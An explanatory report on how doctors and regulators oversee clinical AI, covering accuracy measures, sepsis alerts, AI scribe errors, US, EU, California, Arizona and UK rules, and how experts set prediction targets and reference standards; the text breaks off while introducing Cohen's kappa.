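# Human expertise and oversight in clinical AI: where expert validation is required and how it is arranged

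## What expert oversight of clinical AI covers

Clinical AI is software, usually built with machine learning, that does part of the work of caring for patients. Hospitals and clinics use it to read scans, estimate risk, draft notes and messages, suggest diagnoses and, in a few pilots, renew prescriptions. Expert oversight is the work doctors, nurses and other specialists do to check whether this software is accurate enough to use and to catch its errors once it is in use. The best-known form is the human in the loop, where a person must review an AI output before it takes effect. Experts also do much of their work earlier, while the developer (the company or group that builds a system and places it on the market) is still deciding what to build. They do some of it later, when the deployer (the hospital, clinic or insurer that uses the system) tracks its results over months.

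Most physicians in the United States now use some AI at work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew responses from 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Of those who answered the question about use, 72% had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives a higher figure of 81%, which includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The 2023 survey did not offer that answer, so 72% is the fairer figure to compare with 38%. The comparison is still rough because all the figures are self-reported and the list of tools grew from 15 to 17 in 2026.

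US physicians most commonly use AI to summarize medical research and standards of care (39%). They also use it for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), for visit notes and billing codes (28%), to draft replies to patients' messages (19%), and to help with diagnosis (17%). So the AI output they have to check today is typically text.

### Five kinds of system

An image reader marks signs of disease in scans, photographs or tissue slides. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Half had ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, according to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the software marked suspicious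 findings for them.

A risk score is a number calculated from the data in a patient's record. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. A high score triggers an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

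Drafting tools write text for a clinician to correct and sign. An AI scribe, for example, records the conversation during a visit and writes a note, while other tools draft replies to patients' messages. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes.

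A diagnostic or treatment adviser suggests what is wrong with a patient or what to do about it. It is the clearest example of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or prevention. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

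Finally, an agent acts on its own. An early, narrow example screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and gives its result without a specialist rereading the images. Sánchez notes that, in a trial with 900 people, it met the targets agreed in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) describes newer workflows in which AI generates hypotheses, suggests tests and then proposes a plan. An early mistake in these workflows can affect every later step, and the final plan may look coherent but be clinically wrong.

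### Where experts can intervene

Experts can first intervene when the task is defined. Sánchez recounts an audit of a commercial US algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developer had trained it to predict health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the algorithm failed to select many Black patients. When the auditors replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the proportion of Black patients identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm had predicted spending accurately, so someone with clinical knowledge needed to object to using spending as the target.

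Experts also set the reference standard, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a system, such as biopsy results or an expert panel's verdicts. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, uses the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. Experienced hematologists disagree about how to classify borderline cells. A model trained on one expert's labels picks up that expert's habits, and a majority vote among several experts hides their disagreement.

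The developer then tests the system, and ideally the deployer tests it again, since a system can behave differently in each hospital. Wong and colleagues found that to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Epic model needed a score threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that used another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more patients. Testing a system on a hospital's own patients and data before relying on it is called local validation.

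Once the system is running, clinicians can review individual outputs, as when a physician corrects a draft note or a radiologist looks at the area the software marked. The software can help by withholding an answer when its confidence is below a set level and passing the case to an expert. Gitau imagines a model that gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else. If the model reported only "plasma cell", the clinician would not see that doubt.

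Monitoring can reveal problems that a single review cannot. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that researchers first tested on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When they ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed so much from the earlier data that they had to reset its threshold. Someone also needs the authority to stop a system whose performance has declined. According to the Digital Medicine Society, most health systems are still developing their procedures for updating or withdrawing AI tools.

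### How to read an accuracy figure

Studies of clinical AI often report three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. This last measure matters most to a clinician looking at an alert, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

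MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, provides a worked example. In the data that Wong and colleagues analyzed there, 1.8% of patient encounters involved sepsis, and at the chosen threshold the Epic model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%. Applied to 1,000 patients, and rounded to whole people, those rates give:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 11 | 39 | 50 |
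| No alert | 7 | 943 | 950 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

Only 11 of the 50 alerts are correct, or about one in five. (Wong and colleagues give a positive predictive value of 20%; the difference comes from rounding.) The model wrongly flags 4% of the patients without sepsis, but there are so many of them that the false alerts outnumber all the sepsis cases. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 120 correct alerts and 32 false ones, so nearly four in five alerts would be correct.

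The table also shows why plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare conditions. The model is right about 954 patients, while a program that never raised an alert would be right about 982 but miss everyone with the condition.

Many studies also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four health systems in the study, at 0.92, but four in five of its alerts were false.

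### Faulty text and misplaced trust

Text needs other measures, such as rates of hallucination and omission. A hallucination is false content that a generative model presents as fact. An omission is something the draft leaves out that the clinician would have included. Physicians in the Davis pilot rated 356 of their draft notes and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained real information from the visit in the wrong place, such as a spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's. In 5.3% of the notes, the physician thought an error could do serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had never proposed.

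Other studies report hallucination rates of only 1–3%. *Beyond human ears* notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and inconsistencies, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Some hallucinations are also more dangerous than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that rendered the drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which any reader would notice. The same clinic caught a draft that read like ordinary medical advice but recommended continuing chemotherapy, when the patient had only described a history of cancer treatment.

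Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice while discounting evidence against it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, such as by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked her mammogram. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the clinician misses something because the AI did not flag it. (This differs from an omission in a draft note, which is a fault in the text.) Experiments with mammogram readers have produced both kinds of error. Errors of omission are difficult for any system of review because there is nothing on the screen to question.

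### The case for expert validation, and the case against relying on it

The best argument for expert checking is that people and software tend to fail in different ways. Clinicians get tired and fix on their first idea, as Sánchez notes, while software inherits the flaws of its training data and can become less accurate without anyone noticing when the patient population changes. If these failures are independent, a second check is very valuable. For example, if 5 outputs in 100 are wrong and a reviewer catches four of every five errors, only one wrong output in 100 gets through. The reviewer may also have information that the software cannot have. For instance, only someone who was in the room can say that an examination recorded in the draft note never took place.

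Developers' own figures are a poor substitute for independent evaluation. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. Sánchez reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in one outside evaluation.

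Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the abilities of general-purpose models "jagged" because a system may excel at hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that a model will do routine hospital work well. The Digital Medicine Society cites models that score 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge and 45–69% on clinical decisions, though it warns that many systems in the published literature are no longer in use.

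Good evidence shows that clinicians and AI can do well together. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The Digital Medicine Society also reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI-assisted work in urgent care. But these comparisons are between care with AI and care without it, so they cannot show how much the human check contributed.

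The MASAI trial can support an argument against requiring two radiologists to read every image. In the AI group, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and they found more cancers. Breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University notes, and a two-reader rule would have prevented that reduction in workload.

Review is also slow. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts from the newer Epic model to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, adds that disagreeing with an AI tool takes more effort than agreeing with it. He describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst on ultrasound while an AI tool rates it highly suspicious. Accepting the rating leads to a biopsy the patient may not need, but to reject it the endocrinologist must write a justification, reassure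 the patient and face the blame if the tool turns out to be right. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before they are used, and Toro-Tobon thinks this rests on a "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can reliably catch the errors.

Physicians vary in how carefully they check draft notes. Of the 960 notes in the Davis pilot for which the vendor had editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Physicians may still have read the unedited notes carefully, since 68% of the rated drafts had no faults. Differences between specialties also explain some of the variation, but the 31 physicians probably did not all apply the same standard.

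Reviewers can also reject good advice. In the GPT-4 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used six written cases and a model that is now old, and it does not show why the physicians gained so little. But it is evidence against assuming that a human check always improves the answer.

Expert oversight may also weaken over time. Gitau worries that pathologists who hand routine slides to software will lose the practice they need to notice its mistakes. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about loss of skills, and 70% had strong concerns about today's students and residents.

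Most of these objections apply to clinicians who review single outputs while busy with other work. They are much weaker against expert testing and monitoring, where specialists can set aside time to examine thousands of cases together. For example, clinicians saw the first Epic model's alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have known how many cases it was missing. Researchers found out by comparing its scores with patient outcomes across 38,455 hospital stays.

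## Where the law requires a clinician's judgment

Much of the law on clinical AI relies on the clinician who sees each output. US federal law exempts some software from device regulation because a clinician can check its advice. The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems. California and Arizona reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals, while the United Kingdom still relies largely on general device law and guidance. Few of these rules specify how closely anyone must check an AI output.

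### The four criteria in US device law

In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress made an exception for some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for industry, explains how the agency reads the four criteria that the software must meet:

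1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
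4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria sort products by the data they use. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor produces a pattern of repeated readings, and software that analyzes the pattern is a device. Software that analyzes a scan or a tissue slide is also regulated as a device, even if a radiologist can review its reasoning. Software fails the third criterion if it advises patients or their caregivers, or if it is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgment.

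Under the fourth criterion, clinicians must be able to review the basis of the software's advice themselves. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should cover the data and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. Each recommendation should also come with relevant facts about the patient and a note of any missing or unexpected data. Developers can use another method if it still allows this review.

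Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a product counts as a device can depend on the information it gives the clinician. One product ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by comparing a patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies. It gives the clinician the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows warnings from the drug labels, so the FDA does not regard it as a device. Another product ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the closest studies. The FDA regards it as a device, even though its rankings might be just as accurate.

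### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on January 6, 2026 and a corrected version on January 29. Its previous guidance, from September 2022, treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, because the agency read the third criterion as requiring options for the clinician to weigh. The FDA still reads the criterion that way, but it now says it will use enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements.

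One example is software that recommends a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Another calculates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The 2022 guidance had treated risk scores for a specific disease as devices.

Such a product is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to act. Because the guidance is non-binding, the FDA could change course without a new statute. For now, the developer can sell the product without applying to the FDA, so the developer makes the first judgment about whether only one option is appropriate. That judgment may be open to dispute. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon, and two doctors could reasonably disagree about that referral.

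In 2022 the agency said time-critical software failed the third criterion. It now says such software fails the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. Urgent software is a device under either reading, but the new one limits the agency's leniency toward software that gives a single recommendation, which must also meet the fourth criterion to benefit. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is therefore still a device, as is one that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

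### A sepsis alert and a drug suggestion

The FDA lists sepsis alerts like the one from the Epic model among its examples of devices. Such an alert meets the first criterion if it uses laboratory results and occasional vital signs, because the FDA does not generally treat isolated measurements as a pattern. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings would be a pattern, so an alert that analyzed them would fail. The alert meets the second criterion because laboratory results and vital signs are medical information. It fails the third because an alarm for a particular life-threatening condition is a specific diagnostic output or directive, and the fourth because clinicians have to respond before they have time to examine the basis for the alarm.

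Software that takes a patient's cholesterol levels and demographics from the record and lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs according to a clinical guideline meets the first two criteria, because a cholesterol result is a single laboratory value. It meets the third because it offers the clinician several options. The decision can wait while the clinician reads the guideline, so the software can also meet the fourth criterion, and therefore not be a device, if it identifies the guideline, shows how the patient fits the guideline's criteria and reports any missing data. If it named one drug because only one was appropriate, it would be a device under enforcement discretion, and the developer could still sell it without review.

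A device usually needs FDA authorization before sale, although the agency exempts many low-risk types. The cholesterol software, which suggests a drug, doesn't need authorization. Although both products may use the same hospital records, the FDA assumes that a clinician can properly check a drug suggestion but not a sepsis alarm. That assumption helps determine whether a product gets any federal review before sale. If it is wrong for the drug suggestion, the patient is protected by neither a proper clinician check nor federal review before sale.

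The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the software makes possible. A developer does not have to show that clinicians open the guideline, or that they notice wrong suggestions when they do, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. The agency says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but Toro-Tobon's thyroid example suggests that clinicians can also defer to software when they have plenty of time.

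The exemption is easiest to defend for simple products. Doctors use printed guidelines without federal approval, and software that finds the relevant page adds little risk if the doctor can read that page. The exemption is harder to defend for a machine-learning model, which can also qualify. A clinician can learn from a summary of the model's training data and test results how well it performs in general, but not why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient, which the clinician may need to know to catch an isolated error. The FDA recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, but the developer is again the first to judge whether that explanation is good enough.

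### Human oversight in the European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745), software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it before sale. This applies even if a clinician can check the advice, so the cholesterol software that avoids FDA review would normally need an outside assessment in Europe.

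The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds duties. Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. That covers most AI that reads scans or advises on treatment.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article also requires the developer to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

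Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a doctor to approve every output. A hospital might have a radiologist confirm each finding from one system and oversee another through alarms and audits. The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, but has no equivalent for medicine. Under that rule, at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

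Article 26 applies to the deployer, such as a hospital. The hospital must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. A hospital that assigned oversight to an overworked junior doctor with no power to stop the system would struggle to show that it had met the requirements for authority and support.

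Article 4 also covers AI that is not high-risk, and it has applied since February 2, 2025. As adopted in 2024, it required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy for the systems they used, but it did not prescribe a course or an exam. In its 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy. Hospitals therefore need to check the amended wording rather than rely on the 2024 text.

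Developers do not need a separate assessment under each law. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the notified body checks the Act's requirements as part of its device assessment, and Article 8 lets the developer combine the documentation.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that Annex III of the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage and risk assessment for health insurance. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for medical devices was August 2, 2027.

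Until then, the Medical Device Regulation continues to apply, and it requires developers to reduce the risk of errors in use and monitor their products after sale. But hospitals do not yet have the duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to assign a competent overseer, and for most AI medical devices they will not have it until August 2028.

### California's rules for hospitals and clinics

California's AB 1979, which the governor approved on September 30, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It adds section 22758.5 to the state's Business and Professions Code (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). The section requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever decision support informs a patient's care. It defines decision support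 as AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. This definition covers image-reading software and sepsis alerts, which the FDA's exemption does not.

These organizations also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The first ban would probably cover AI that renews prescriptions by itself, as in a Utah pilot. The section does not apply to documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as appointment reminders. It is less clear how it applies to an AI scribe that proposes a treatment in its draft note.

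Earlier drafts of AB 1979 were stricter. The April 9 version banned AI from any task that replaced a licensed professional's judgment, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April 23 draft prohibited clinical decisions based solely on the output of decision support and required a professional to exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators first replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise" and later removed the ban on decisions based solely on AI.

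Under the April 23 draft of AB 1979, a hospital could have broken the law if a doctor approved a recommendation without considering it. The final text instead requires the hospital to take reasonable steps so that the doctor can consider it. Suppose software lines up 60 treatment recommendations and offers one button to approve them all. The final text does not expressly forbid batch approval, set a minimum time for each patient or require the doctor to record a reason. A licensing board could still argue that a hospital that allowed five minutes for all 60 had not taken reasonable steps.

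The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who violate AB 1979. When a violation amounts to practicing without a license, the relevant licensing board can also seek an injunction. The section sets no fine of its own for hospitals.

California's *AB 3030*, in force since January 1, 2025, added section 1339.75 to the Health and Safety Code. The section applies when a facility or practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Administrative messages, such as those about billing, are exempt.

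These requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, so a clinic can either label an AI message or have a provider check it. The statute does not specify how thorough the check must be. A patient whose doctor only skims the draft could be worse off than one who receives a labeled message, because the label may have been the only sign that software wrote it.

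### Coverage decisions in California and Arizona

Health insurers also use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, amended section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code and section 10123.135 of the Insurance Code. It bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

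SB 1120 also regulates the software. A tool must use the patient's own clinical information where applicable and may not base its determination solely on data about a group. Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes, and state regulators can inspect it. SB 1120 is stronger than AB 1979 in one respect, because it combines a named decision-maker with continuing checks on the system.

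Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 1, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a case before the insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. "Any other source" includes software as well as nurses and outside contractors.

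Both laws mainly protect patients against wrongful refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve requests automatically. That is reasonable in most cases, since an approval lets the patient have care that a doctor has already recommended. Arizona's requirement of individual review makes it hard to defend signing a batch of denials at once, and California's list of things to consider has a similar effect. But neither law sets a minimum review time, so a reviewer could still spend only seconds on each case, with the software's recommendation already on the screen. Neither law generally applies to employers that fund their own health plans, because federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

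### The United Kingdom's position and plans

The United Kingdom has no statute specifically requiring clinicians to review the output of clinical AI. As with the FDA's exemption, though, the expectation that they will review it helps keep some products outside device regulation by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the agency's recent guidance on voice tools, under which products intended solely to transcribe or summarize consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for a clinician to review" are not currently medical devices. The errors that physicians found in the Davis pilot's drafts show how much work the expected review requires of clinicians.

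Many developers of AI medical devices place their own products in Class I, the lowest risk class, and register them without independent assessment. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an expert body that the MHRA set up to advise on reform, concluded that some of these products may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

The commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. The official press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), lists "meaningful human oversight" among the public's conditions for supporting AI in health care. In workshops, 78 members of the public made accuracy their top priority and treated human oversight as a critical condition.

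The recommendations place much of that oversight at the level of the system. New models would first receive a limited authorization, and hospitals would use them under close supervision. Developers would have to show that a model works safely in practice before receiving fuller authorization, and monitoring would continue while the product was in use. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from HSSIB, England's health care safety investigator, welcomes another proposal, for MHRA guidance on how developers should account for human factors in design and testing. That guidance could help developers find out, before a product reaches a hospital, whether clinicians notice its errors.

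The commission also wants to spread responsibility more widely. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists separate recommendations for contracts that divide duties between manufacturers and providers, national guidance on readiness for AI, and staff training. According to HTN, clearer contracts should help keep frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility once a system is in use.

Some of the proposals would loosen the rules. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* notes that the commission wants clarity on when certain low-risk decision support tools are not medical devices. This could bring British law closer to the FDA's approach, and the MHRA, like the FDA, would then have to decide how far to trust a clinician's review. techUK, which represents technology companies, welcomes the change. The commission also proposes regulating products by function, so a voice tool that transcribes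 a visit and suggests a diagnosis could face closer scrutiny for suggesting the diagnosis.

The government said on October 6, 2026 that it would take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). That decision did not itself change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA plans to consult on new rules for classifying software, and to publish a detailed implementation plan, by spring 2027.

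### Who must review what

The table separates legal duties to review from reviews that regulators only assume.

| Use | Jurisdiction | Who must review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline-based drug suggestion that meets the four criteria | US (federal) | The device exemption assumes a clinician can review the basis but does not require it | Before the treatment decision |
| Sepsis alert | US (federal) | The FDA, under its device rules | Usually before sale |
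| AI medical device that needs a notified body | EU | The notified body | Before sale |
| The same device in a hospital | EU | A competent, trained person whom the hospital assigns; approval of each output is not a general requirement | During use, from August 2, 2028 |
| AI advice on diagnosis, treatment or timing of care | California (AB 1979) | A licensed provider must retain the ability to use independent judgment | Whenever the advice informs care, from January 1, 2027 |
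| AI message about a patient's clinical information | California (AB 3030) | A licensed or certified provider, unless the message carries a disclaimer and contact instructions | Before sending |
| Insurer's denial, delay or change of care for medical necessity | California (SB 1120) | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Before the decision |
| Insurer's denial for medical necessity | Arizona (HB 2175) | The insurer's medical director, case by case | Before the denial |
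| Voice tool that only transcribes, summarizes, drafts letters or suggests codes | UK | The MHRA's guidance assumes a clinician will review the output | Before use of the draft |

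## How experts define the task and the correct answers

Before a developer trains a clinical AI system, someone has to decide what it is for, which data it will use, exactly what it will predict and which answers count as correct. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to find later, because the developer usually tests the system using the same assumptions.

### Choosing what to predict

The intended use determines which errors matter most. Gitau points out that a screening tool should above all avoid missing cases, while a tool for confirming a suspected diagnosis may need a different balance. Overall accuracy is a poor goal for a sepsis alert, and it is equally poor for a classifier of bone marrow cells, because plasma cells may make up only 1–15% of the cells at a patient's first assessment. The diagnosis of myeloma depends partly on whether they reach 10%.

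The US care-management algorithm that predicted health spending in place of illness shows how a reasonable-looking target can go wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, target and predictions, along with patients' health records. The hospital used the algorithm's scores to select patients for a program that offered extra nursing and primary care to people with complex needs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

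The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its target was total medical spending in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, that spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

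Spending was an inaccurate measure of illness because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including poor transportation, competing demands from work, distrust and discrimination.

Cost was a defensible target because the program aimed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. But care-management programs work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and they can increase spending on primary care and help at home. Someone who knew how the programs worked could have argued for a target more closely tied to preventing deterioration.

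To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data. They then looked at the patients whom each model scored at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
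| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group but was somewhat worse at finding the most expensive patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This brought the proportion of Black patients to 46.5%, well above what any of the retrained models achieved.

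Doctors could correct the scores when they decided whom to enroll, but they corrected little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so the doctors were only partly responsible for the shortfall. Still, a better prediction target would have corrected far more than their review did.

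The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change on stored data, and in 2019 they were still working toward a version for hospitals. The researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study.

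### Making a reference standard

Even with a good target, such as whether a patient has cancer, someone must establish the correct answer for each case. A biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious area on a mammogram is cancer. But doctors do not biopsy women whose images look normal, so biopsies alone cannot show how many cancers a system missed. Researchers therefore follow the women who were not biopsied to see who develops cancer. Follow-up takes a year or more and cannot always distinguish a cancer that was visible on the original image from one that grew later.

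Many conditions have no practical test of this kind, so developers rely on expert readers. Ideally, several experts judge each case without seeing one another's answers. The developer can take the majority verdict or ask the experts to resolve their disagreements, a process called adjudication.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, used adjudication to grade 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. The grades run from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 means doubtful signs. One radiologist and two radiology residents graded every image separately, without seeing earlier labels or AI predictions. The researchers mixed in ten extra images, chosen to include more doubtful knees, to make the readers less inclined to treat the task as a yes-or-no question. If all three readers placed a knee clearly on the healthy side or clearly on the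 diseased side, that verdict stood. The readers met to discuss the other images and ended up placing 23 of the 50 in grade 1.

A simple majority vote would have hidden much of this doubt. Gitau suggests keeping the split so that a model can learn which cases are borderline. For example, if one reader in three calls a knee diseased, it would be labeled two-thirds healthy and one-third diseased. Discussion also has a flaw, since the result depends on how the conversation goes. In the knee study, images with identical sets of independent grades were sometimes given different final grades at the meeting.

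### Measuring agreement between experts

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two readers give the same answer. It can be misleading, because two people who both call most images normal will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

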